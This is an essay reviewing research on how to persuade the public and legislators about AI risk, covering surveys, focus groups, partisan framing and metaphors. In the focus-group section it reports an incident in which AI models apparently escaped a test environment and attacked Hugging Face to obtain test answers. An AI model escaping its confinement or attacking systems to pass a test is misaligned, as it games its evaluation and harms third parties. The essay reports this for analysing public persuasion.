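A longer argument about extinction had a larger effect on some people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

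Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys, which asked for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies continued largely unimpeded. Respondents chose between broad ranges, and the median rose by one range, from 50% to 70%. The mean rose by only 6 points, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer.

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
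|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, which is encouraging for anyone explaining extinction risk to people who haven't heard the case before. The apparent fall among experts comes from just two people. Counterarguments had reversed the effect in the first AI Impacts survey but didn't this time, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

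These newcomers weren't typical, though. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and the audience's average estimate was already about 50% before the talk. There was no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number after hearing Soares. Kestin and Soares didn't ask about party, so we can't tell from their survey whether the talk worked equally well on Democrats and Republicans.

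Self-reports of persuasion are even weaker evidence. In a small pilot study, Noah Wilson had people spend about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. As in the 1979 death penalty study, people were judging how much their own views had changed, so the true effect could be much smaller.

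### Why might extinction put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why existential risk ranked low. They admit that applying these theories to AI is "inferential" and call for controlled experiments. Their own results give some reason to doubt the explanations.

The first explanation offered is terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing worldview. If this explained the ranking, other messages that bring death to mind should have done badly too. But the theme of weapons of mass destruction did better than inequality and mental health. The children theme came second, even though the subject repeatedly led people in the focus groups to mention Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots.

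The researchers also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a successful example of public persuasion. In a footnote, they say viewers could relate to it because many had lived through the Second World War. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the film's reminders of death didn't put viewers off.

Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and most people guess far too low. Someone who makes this mistake might dismiss a story in which AI systems improve themselves very quickly. This is plausible, but the researchers report no measure of how well respondents understood such growth, so we can't tell from their test whether this explanation is right.

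The third explanation is that people have no personal reference point for extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues base this on the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself, but people can remember a message without being persuaded by it. If personal relevance explained the ranking, the jobs theme should have appealed most to people of working age and the children theme most to parents. Instead, both themes did especially well among people aged 65 and over, and people without children ranked the children theme second.

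People may worry about jobs partly on behalf of others. In a March 2026 survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, 79% were concerned that AI would leave young people with fewer job opportunities. Only 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year.

Vividness may matter more than personal relevance. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward in which 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk such as deepfakes or chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, but stories about an individual victim raised it slightly more than stories built on statistics, even though the victim was someone other than the reader. Readers also found the stories about individuals more vivid.

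A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI will cause extinction. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why people rejected a public statement, signed by AI scientists and executives, that called for making extinction risk from AI a global priority. Many said other problems mattered more, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. These answers don't rule out fear of death as an explanation, since people might not recognize it in themselves. But disbelief also fits the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, where people thought immediate harms were more likely.

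### Concern, priority and party

The better argument for focusing on jobs and children is that they might make people treat AI as urgent. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain (2026) calculates in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of voters think extinction is likely but don't treat AI as a top issue. Convincing more people that extinction is possible won't help much if they don't treat AI as a top issue either.

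Trippenbach and colleagues cite Google searches as some support for focusing on familiar harms. Few people searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when news of Raine's suicide spread. They acknowledge that searches follow the news and may not lead to lasting activism. They hope that laws prompted by familiar harms will also reduce catastrophic risks, but that depends on whether support for addressing those harms carries over to catastrophic risks.

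A speaker can also cite both kinds of harm. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems and then moving to catastrophic ones, based on conservative and liberal focus groups.

The jobs theme could still become partisan. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that, in tests of more than 1,000 political videos, populist videos about AI and jobs raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One sample script accuses politicians of serving corporations and ends with "They work for the bots. We work for you." ITIF, a technology policy think tank, dismisses Blue Rose's survey in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) as a Democratic messaging document with slanted questions.

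The videos succeeded in winning votes for a party, which doesn't show that they made anyone more worried about AI or more supportive of regulation. If Democratic candidates adopt the script, warnings about jobs may become a party cue. Researchers would then need to test a plain sentence about job losses and an attack on politicians who "work for the bots" separately among Republicans, even though both might fall under the same theme in a MaxDiff survey.

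## Do real incidents persuade better than expert warnings?

Messages about existential risk came last in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, possibly because many people don't believe in the danger. A speaker can try to make it believable by citing experts who expect a catastrophe, or by describing something smaller that has already happened. Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that a real incident works better, especially with conservatives. But the firm that ran them changed several things at once, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from using a real incident.

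### Two rounds of focus groups

The research firm Engagious ran its dial-test groups on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women listened to a script about AI, turning a dial as they listened to show their reactions. The script began with current problems, moved on to catastrophic ones, and ended with six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

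In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident. OpenAI (2026) had disclosed that its AI models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to the test. According to Engagious, the account had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer dismissed the catastrophic risks as fearmongering, and many were horrified.

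Most of them were hearing about the incident for the first time. Yet Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) had covered it on 21 July, and Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) described it in *Time* three days later. Evidently an incident can make national news and still be new to most of the people a campaigner wants to reach.

The incident seems to have affected what people believed more than what they wanted done. In July, participants had supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. In August, conservatives accepted government regulation "grudgingly". In both rounds, they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

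### What the focus groups can't establish

Engagious credits the incident with the improvement, which is plausible, but the script also changed in other ways. The claim that AI is making people dumber had done poorly because users didn't think it applied to them, and Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The new script also admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. Removing the executives might have helped by itself, if conservatives disliked them. No group heard a script with neither the executives nor the incident, so there is no baseline for either version.

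Engagious also did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the August participants may have been more worried about AI from the start, or may have seen more news about it. Focus groups are small, and their members hear one another, so one horrified person can influence the rest. Engagious gives no group sizes or dial scores, so we can't judge how large a "sizable" effect was.

It doesn't name a sponsor either. That would be useful to know, because the summary reads like advice to a campaign for AI regulation. It describes a "compelling narrative" for safety rules and dismisses many of the arguments in an opposing, optimistic script as weak.

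A survey experiment could test the main claim properly by randomly assigning Democrats and Republicans to the executives' warnings, the incident, or neither, while keeping the rest of the script the same. Until then, the focus groups give good reason to try the incident on conservatives, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many it would persuade.

### Why might conservatives ignore the executives?

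The reaction to the executives is slightly puzzling. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Republicans had more confidence in AI companies than Democrats did, so one might expect conservatives to listen more to the people who run them.

Trust in the companies may weaken the warning, because someone who expects OpenAI to develop AI responsibly may conclude that Altman has the danger under control. The names could also have worked as party cues. Musk worked for the Trump administration in 2025, while Amodei's company, Anthropic, has clashed with it. The script named all three men together, so Engagious's results can't show whether one of them put conservatives off.

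Listeners may also suspect executives of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this would make. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI could cause a catastrophe. She expects executives to warn about it with probability 0.8 if the danger is real, and with probability 0.6 if it isn't. After hearing their warning, her estimate should be

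(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 25%.

The warning barely moves her because she expected to hear it anyway. An AI model that attacks a company is better evidence if she thinks it would rarely happen in a world where AI was safe. Say she gives such an incident a probability of 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't. Her estimate then rises to

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 60%.

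This calculation depends heavily on how she interprets the incident. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. If she learns this and decides that such an incident had a probability of 0.2 even in a safe world, her estimate is only 27%, slightly more than the executives achieved.

An opponent would surely bring up the safeguards, and could add that Hugging Face stopped the attack and that, as Booth acknowledges, the immediate consequences were limited. Booth reports that observers consider the incident the first real-world case of loss of control, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that nobody has a clear way to regain control. A speaker could fairly reply that the models got out of the test environment OpenAI had meant to confine them to.

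It isn't clear which side of that exchange an audience would find more persuasive. Engagious tested an optimistic script, but it was about the benefits of AI, such as better health and more food, and the summary mentions no rebuttal of the incident. Counterarguments reversed the effect in the first AI Impacts survey, so speakers who use the Hugging Face incident would do well to be the first to mention the reduced safeguards.

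Experts may also be more persuasive when they explain their reasons. The July script relied on three famous names, whereas Nate Soares made his case at length at the Harvard event. Kestin and Soares found that the share of the Harvard audience who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. That audience was very different from a focus group of conservatives, but the Engagious tests don't show that experts can't persuade anyone.

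### Real victims and invented ones

Tabi Ward's experiment provides more careful evidence about examples, although it didn't include expert warnings. It compared stories about individual victims with stories built on statistics. The stories covered deepfakes, chemical weapons, biased facial recognition and harmful chatbots. Ward's team drafted them with ChatGPT and edited them to keep length and tone consistent. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

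*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that the individual stories had an advantage of 0.06 on the study's scale of concern (p = 0.016). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 2% of the time. The researchers estimated that 0.04 of the difference came from readers finding the individual stories more vivid. The remaining 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Whether the risk felt controllable made almost no difference.

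That estimate doesn't prove that vividness caused the concern. The researchers chose which story people read but had no control over how vivid each reader found it. Someone who was already alarmed might describe the same story as more vivid.

The wider claim, that a single victim moves people more than a statistic does, also calls for caution. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) made this claim about charitable donations in their classic study, *Sympathy and callousness*. Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 and found no support for the claim. Ward's result is about concern rather than donations, so it could still hold, but a campaigner shouldn't expect much from adding a name and a face.

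The most compelling story in Ward's experiment was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only hypothetical one, as the others came from news reports. This seems to conflict with Engagious's conclusion that catastrophic risks become plausible only with a "real world example of actual harm". But a nerve agent is more frightening than a biased camera, so the story may have succeeded because of its subject, despite being invented. To test whether it matters that a story really happened, researchers would need to give everyone the same story and tell only half of them that it was true.

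The Hugging Face incident had no individual victim. The target was a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and few people outside the industry have reason to care about it. If the account did persuade conservatives, it probably did so mainly by showing that an AI system could behave this way, rather than by evoking sympathy.

### Stories for legislators

Campaigners also have to persuade politicians, who might prefer facts to stories. Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested this in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar on AI policy. They randomly varied whether each email contained a story, expert information or only some background about the think tank, and whether it emphasized technological competition or ethics, which made six versions.

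One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The expert information was more neutral and factual, and came with a fact sheet. To measure interest, the researchers recorded who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Compared with the background email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, about 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to a story. Offices in states with little experience of AI policy were more responsive to both, and so were offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

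Schiff and Schiff report that emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition, regardless of party. That is encouraging for anyone who worries that Republican legislators will ignore a story like the one about Williams. But a click shows only that somebody in the office, possibly a staff member, was curious, and a legislator might click on a story to argue with it. The expert information wasn't a warning about catastrophe, so this experiment can't explain why the executives did badly with conservatives.

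An experiment on childcare policy shows why the difference between interest and support matters. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) surveyed 623 state legislators in late 2019. Some read about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who couldn't find affordable care for their two children. Others read a plain argument for public spending on childcare, both the story and the argument, or nothing. The researchers expected the story to raise support for the policies, but found that stories could lower it.

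The same team had previously found that a story about childcare raised support among the general public, regardless of their politics. So a story that persuades voters may not persuade the officials they elect. Winett and colleagues point out that legislators have to weigh costs and trade-offs for a whole population, while most other people think about what a family needs. A legislator who reads about one couple may wonder what it would cost to help everyone in the same situation.

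About 8% of the invited legislators took part, and Democrats were more likely to do so than Republicans, so the result may not apply to legislators in general. It also may not apply to AI policy, which doesn't usually involve subsidies for families. Evidence for Action, the programme that funded the research, sensibly concludes in its summary of *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that a message can do well on average but still reduce support in some groups, so advocates should test messages on more groups.

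Evidence on officials and AI hasn't advanced much since then. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), which runs to April of that year, lists no published repeat of the email experiment. More recent surveys of local officials by Hatz and colleagues recorded opinions but didn't test messages. In late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, an email about AI may have interested legislators partly because the subject was new to them. A repeat today would be more useful if researchers asked legislators about a particular bill.

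### "Science fiction that happened"

After hearing about Hugging Face, participants in the August focus groups started bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, *Maximum Overdrive* and episodes of *Star Trek*. They chose the titles themselves, but Engagious thinks they may have turned to film and television partly because the script had already acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood.

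People who write about AI risk disagree about whether comparing it to films helps. Some argue that most people have never thought about how an AI system could escape its makers' control, and a film gives them something to picture. Engagious calls the films a "familiar reference point". Others argue that people know the films are made up, so they can easily laugh off a warning that reminds them of one.

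The August groups offer some support for the first view, since films came up among people who were taking the danger seriously. But those people had just heard about a real incident. The programmer Willison (2026) also pairs fiction with a real incident in his headline, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, acknowledging the resemblance to science fiction while pointing out that the event took place. A speaker who cites a film without a real incident could not give that answer.

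In the earlier experiment, pictures of menacing robots neither lowered nor raised support for developing AI. Support should have fallen if the pictures had made the danger easier to imagine, and might have risen if they had made it seem silly, so the result doesn't favour either side. The pictures may have had no effect because most people have already seen plenty of film robots.

Films can also lead people to imagine the wrong danger. In *Maximum Overdrive*, trucks and household machines start killing people for reasons unrelated to their design. In *The Terminator*, a military system sets out to exterminate humanity. OpenAI says its models, by contrast, were "hyperfocused" on solving a test. Someone who expects a murderous robot might find that reassuring, but a system that will attack a company to pass a test is close to what people who worry about alignment fear.

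One reader raised a similar concern about Ward's study in the comments on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The post had criticized a well-known thought experiment about asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, because it is hard to see why the request is dangerous. The reader replied that the strawberry was meant to illustrate a technical problem, not to frighten anyone, and that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also learn something true. The post's author largely agreed.

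By that standard, *2001* is a better film to mention than *The Terminator*. Its computer, HAL, kills most of the crew because they have become an obstacle to its mission, and refuses to let the last astronaut back into the ship. HAL doesn't hate them, and its builders never meant it to do any of this.

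## What happens when the example belongs to one political side?

A film like *2001* isn't associated with either party, but many real examples of AI harm are associated with one. Democrats who warn about AI often talk about racial bias, policing and the environment. Republicans talk about censorship, chatbots with liberal opinions, and threats to faith and family. Each set of examples plausibly puts off the other side, but no experiment appears to have tested this directly. The FrameWorks Institute ran the largest study of the examples Democrats favour, but published no results by party.

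### Two kinds of biased AI

Politicians in both parties complain that AI is biased, but they mean different things. In December 2025, Democrats in Congress reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which would stop companies from using discriminatory algorithms in critical decisions about people's lives and require tests before and after release (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act*, 2025). The San Antonio Observer reports that Senator Ed Markey blamed the "AI garbage problem", meaning that AI tools inherit historical bias from their training data, and gave mortgage algorithms as an example.

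The Hub News' *The US Needs a Law to Stop Algorithms From Being Racist* describes simulations of AI résumé screening in which the systems selected white-associated names 85.1% of the time and Black-associated names 8.6% of the time.

President Trump's July 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), calls diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI". It cites one model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other races, and a third that said a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Trump said that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Michigan Public, 2025).

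There is also evidence for this complaint. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarizes several studies in which chatbots leaned left on political questionnaires. It also covers a study in which people preferred neutral answers but perceived a left-leaning slant in many chatbots' responses on American topics.

Someone could easily worry about both problems, since in each case a system has picked up something from its training that users didn't ask for and may not notice. In politics, though, the two concerns have come into conflict. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about hiring, education and banking. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The order claimed that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results", according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025).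 It presents a ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of "ideological bias", as The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) explains.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, calls the Colorado law a "one-way ratchet" because it allows unequal treatment that increases diversity or makes up for past discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* replies that the order is mostly a way to attack disparate impact liability, the rule that a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects.

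Trump uses his examples to support orders that favor limited regulation of AI. The July order covers only models the federal government buys, and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. The December order tries to stop states from regulating AI. Stories about "woke AI" could therefore make Republicans more worried about AI without making them want more rules.

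News coverage can also link an example to a political party. In its report on the civil rights bill, Fox News referred to "what Democrats describe as" biased algorithms. It also quoted Representative Ayanna Pressley on the "Black, Brown, and marginalized communities" who suffer most from them. A Fox reader therefore learns about the harm and which party objects to it at the same time.

### Jobs and children in religious language

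Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, shows that a politician can frame widely shared worries in conservative terms. In a September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, he warned of millions of Americans out of work. He also said that Meta had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and that ChatGPT had encouraged a teenager to kill himself. Jobs and children were the themes that did best in the Seismic test. But his office's press release, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), presents the speech as an attack on transhumanism, the ambition to transcend human limits through technology, and Hawley ended by saying that people are "creatures—not gods".

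He went further in June 2026 at a gala for American Compass, a conservative think tank. *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), from his office, quotes him asking Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant", meaning a moral agreement under God that binds the nation. First Things' *The American Covenant’s Answer to AI*, a longer version of the argument, compares AI with industrialization and credits the eight-hour working day to reformers who argued on religious grounds that "a man is not a machine".

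Later that month, Hawley spoke to the Teamsters union. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) reports that he criticized "mega corporations" and defended fair wages and decent working conditions.

Hawley's speeches show what he expects to work, but they aren't evidence that it does. If he puts off some Democrats, the cause may be his party or his religious language rather than his examples, since many Democrats also worry about lost jobs and chatbots that harm children.

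### Echoes, amplifiers and social justice

The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, recommends examples clearly associated with one political side. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), it advises advocates to present AI as a matter of social justice and to describe its effects on "Black, Brown, and low-income communities". It wants people to see bias as a product of society rather than a glitch or one programmer's prejudice.

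FrameWorks ran three online survey experiments with American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. It randomly assigned each participant to read one short message or none. The first survey, with 1,557 people, tested six messages that defined AI or explained how bias gets into its results. The second, with 2,931, tested twelve, including appeals to fairness, rights, justice and government responsibility. The third, with 3,379, tested fourteen, including several metaphors.

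All twelve messages in the second survey named Black, Brown and low-income communities, so that survey can't show what naming them added, even for the average reader. The only people who didn't see those words saw no message at all. In the third survey, six of the fourteen messages named these communities.

The institute recommends two metaphors. One says that AI "echoes" the biases in its data, which come from society. The other says that AI "amplifies" those biases and so spreads them further. FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement gives these effects, compared with people who read nothing:

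| Message | Belief | Change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% | No |
| Echo, with a line about power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% | Yes |
| Amplify | AI is unbiased | −3.99% | Yes |
| Amplify | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57% | Marginal |

The line saying that the powerful "have lots of control and the rest of us have very little" may have made the echo metaphor more effective, but FrameWorks compared each version only with the control group. None of the echo and amplify messages in the surveys named a racial group, so these results aren't evidence for naming one.

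The results also warrant caution because, with 32 messages and many outcomes, some effects would reach significance by chance, and the supplement graphs only results that support the recommendations. The surveys also asked about policies, such as making companies check their products for bias every year, but Appendix F, which contains the effect sizes, gives no results for any of them. Yet in *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for advocates, FrameWorks says that talking about power increases support for regulation.

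The evidence for the social-justice examples is thinner still. FrameWorks recommends three:

- **Policing:** Police use AI to decide where to patrol. The system learns from past arrests, which are higher in Black neighbourhoods because police have patrolled them more heavily, so it sends more police there.
- **Child welfare:** Social workers use AI to estimate the risk that a child will go into foster care. The system counts the use of public benefits, which many disabled parents rely on, so it can lead to more of their children being taken away.
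- **Health care:** Insurers use AI to decide who needs extra care. The system looks at past spending, and Black families have had less money to spend, so Black patients miss out.

The survey experiments didn't include these examples. FrameWorks tried them in six online focus groups in August 2023, with 36 people in total. It reports that the examples moved the conversation from existential threats to preventing harm, and that all the participants agreed AI should not cause harm, though few people of any party would disagree with that.

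About 40% of FrameWorks' survey respondents were Republicans and 49% were Democrats, counting those who leaned toward either party. But Appendix F doesn't break down the results by party, so the study can't show whether these examples narrow the audience. If the groups were equal in size, about 225 people read each message, including about 90 Republicans. If answers had a standard deviation of 20 points on the institute's 100-point scale, the margin of error for one message's effect on Republicans would be about six points either way. Pooling the twelve messages in the second survey would reduce it to about four points, enough to detect a large backlash but not a small one.

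This gap may not trouble FrameWorks much. Its toolkit ends by addressing "progressive movements", which may care more about rallying their own supporters than about persuading Republicans. FrameWorks also counts it as a success that its definition of AI calms fears of a takeover, so its goals differ from those of people worried about alignment.

The surveys also ended before Colorado passed its law and before Trump signed either order, so Republicans may now be quicker to see algorithmic bias as the other side's issue.

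### AI's electricity use

Environmental harm is another example that people may associate with Democrats. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans. Some people read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Others read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and a control group read neither. Whether the information came from scientists or a news article made almost no difference.

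The table shows the main results, on scales from −100 to +100.

| Opinion | Control group | Effect of positive message | Effect of negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | 32.8 | +1.8 | −10.5 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| The government should subsidize AI-enabled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

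The negative message changed people's beliefs about the environment far more than their support for regulation. The 5.4-point rise in that support was statistically significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned, which looks only for an increase, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The evidence is weaker still without adjustments for respondents' characteristics. The question was about environmental rules, so someone could agree with it without caring whether companies can control their systems.

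Brodeur and colleagues do not report whether the effects differed by party. They had planned to compare people by their use of AI and their trust in scientists and the media, but left this to future work. Partisan differences are plausible, since polls find that Democrats worry more than Republicans about AI's environmental impact. All the messages began "As we face the challenges of climate change", which might put off a reader who doubts that climate change is a serious problem. A message about household bills could use the same facts about electricity and might affect Republicans differently.

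### Is it the harm or the remedy that divides people?

Surveys give some idea of how conservatives feel about the underlying goals. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey in which 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans rated, from 1 to 7, how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service. The last column below shows how Americans' ratings differed with each step from liberal to conservative on a seven-point scale, after accounting for party, age, gender and other characteristics.

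| Feature | United States | Germany | Change per step to the right (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 | −0.05 |
| Preventing dangerous or illegal content | 5.65 | 5.29 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Reducing bias between groups | 5.54 | 4.75 | −0.11 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 | +0.02 (not significant) |

In the United States, ratings of reducing bias had the clearest link to ideology. Other things being equal, the most conservative Americans rated it about 0.7 points lower than the most liberal, but still rated it about 5.2, well above the middle of the scale. But the question didn't mention race, and some conservatives may have been thinking of bias against conservatives.

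Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also found that German respondents further to the right cared less about promoting positive social values. Their results show no significant link between ideology and support for this goal among American respondents, although they write that there is one.

In surveys of local officials by Hatz and colleagues, Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of bias audits for hiring systems and of rules on AI in sentencing and parole (the regression coefficients for being Republican were −0.39 and −0.40). The coefficient for AI regulation in general was similar, at −0.36, so these officials may have objected more to regulation itself than to the subject of discrimination.

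*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) offers another hint that people disagree more about remedies than about harms. White and non-white participants judged algorithms for bail decisions. They differed only over the "affirmative" algorithm, which is meant to help disadvantaged groups and which non-white participants considered fairer than white participants did. Both groups judged the discriminatory algorithm similarly. Political leaning affected some judgements, but only slightly.

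If conservatives object mainly to the remedy, a speaker might keep the résumé example but propose a different remedy, such as testing hiring software before using it on real applicants. That wouldn't require special treatment of any group, the feature of Colorado's law that MRC Free Speech America dislikes. This suggestion is a guess based on surveys, and Republicans might still dislike the example.

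### Should speakers avoid these examples?

There is a good case for using examples of discrimination. Discrimination by algorithms is already happening, unlike a permanent loss of control. A speaker who lists the harms of AI but leaves out discrimination to keep Republicans comfortable gives a misleading account, and the people who face that discrimination may reasonably conclude that the speaker doesn't care about them. They are also natural allies. Representative Yvette Clarke, who chairs the Congressional Black Caucus, sponsored the civil rights bill, and TheGrio's *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans* (2025) quotes her calling any further inaction "totally unacceptable". But there is little evidence on how well such examples mobilize people. FrameWorks measured beliefs and opinions, not whether anyone then contacted a politician or joined a campaign.

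The argument against using examples associated with one political side is that some listeners will decide the issue belongs to their opponents. This is still a prediction, based on Kahan's work on antagonistic memes. The Zika stories in that work were full of grievances, but a speaker can describe biased résumé software without such grievances. The best evidence about AI, the email experiment with state legislators, points the other way, though it measured interest rather than support for a law.

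Two other AI experiments are relevant to this question but don't answer it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some people about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones, and asked whether the development of powerful AI should stop. It varied the party responsible but not the kind of harm. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers warned Republicans that chatbots might lean left and Democrats that they might lean right. The warnings made the chatbots less persuasive and show how easily a speaker can adapt the charge of bias to either party, but the experiment was about trust in chatbots, not support for regulating AI.

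Someone speaking to a mixed audience could mention both the résumé software and the altered pictures of the Founding Fathers as cases of training that went wrong. That might reassure each side that the speaker isn't working for the other. It might also annoy both sides. Many Democrats, for example, would resent seeing job discrimination treated as no more serious than a silly picture.

Concentrated power may be a safer subject. Hawley warns that AI will "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen", and FrameWorks' best-performing metaphor conveyed much the same idea without mentioning race or religion. But nobody has shown that this message works equally well with both parties, and the success of Blue Rose's populist videos for Democrats suggests that it could also become associated with one side.

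## Do metaphors for AI change what people want done about it?

Even speakers who avoid divisive examples have to describe AI somehow. They might call it a tool, a mind or a creature, and call the effort to build it a race or a war. Experiments suggest that the choice of metaphor usually changes opinion only slightly, although each metaphor seems to imply a response, since people use tools, cage dangerous creatures and try to win races. The choice may matter more in lawmaking, where officials and judges have to decide which existing rules fit AI.

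### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence for the power of metaphor comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011). Participants read a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison and suggested what the city should do. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" Addison, and half that it was a "virus infecting" it. The crime figures were identical in both versions.

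The researchers had already asked 28 other people how they would deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then cage or kill it. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading. If metaphors guide reasoning, readers should propose similar remedies for crime.

In the first experiment, 74% of the students who read about crime as a beast suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of those who read about it as a virus. The rest suggested social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most said the crime figures had. Four online experiments then varied how people encountered the words "beast" and "virus".

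| Experiment | Where the words appeared | Chose enforcement (beast) | Chose enforcement (virus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Throughout the report | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | One word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | In a synonym task before the report | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | One word in the first sentence | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | One word in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

In experiments 4 and 5, people chose which part of the problem to investigate, so "enforcement" there means looking into the police or prisons. The third experiment suggests that thinking about beasts isn't enough to change people's answers, and that they have to read that crime is a beast. The fifth suggests that a metaphor has to come early, so it can affect how people understand what follows.

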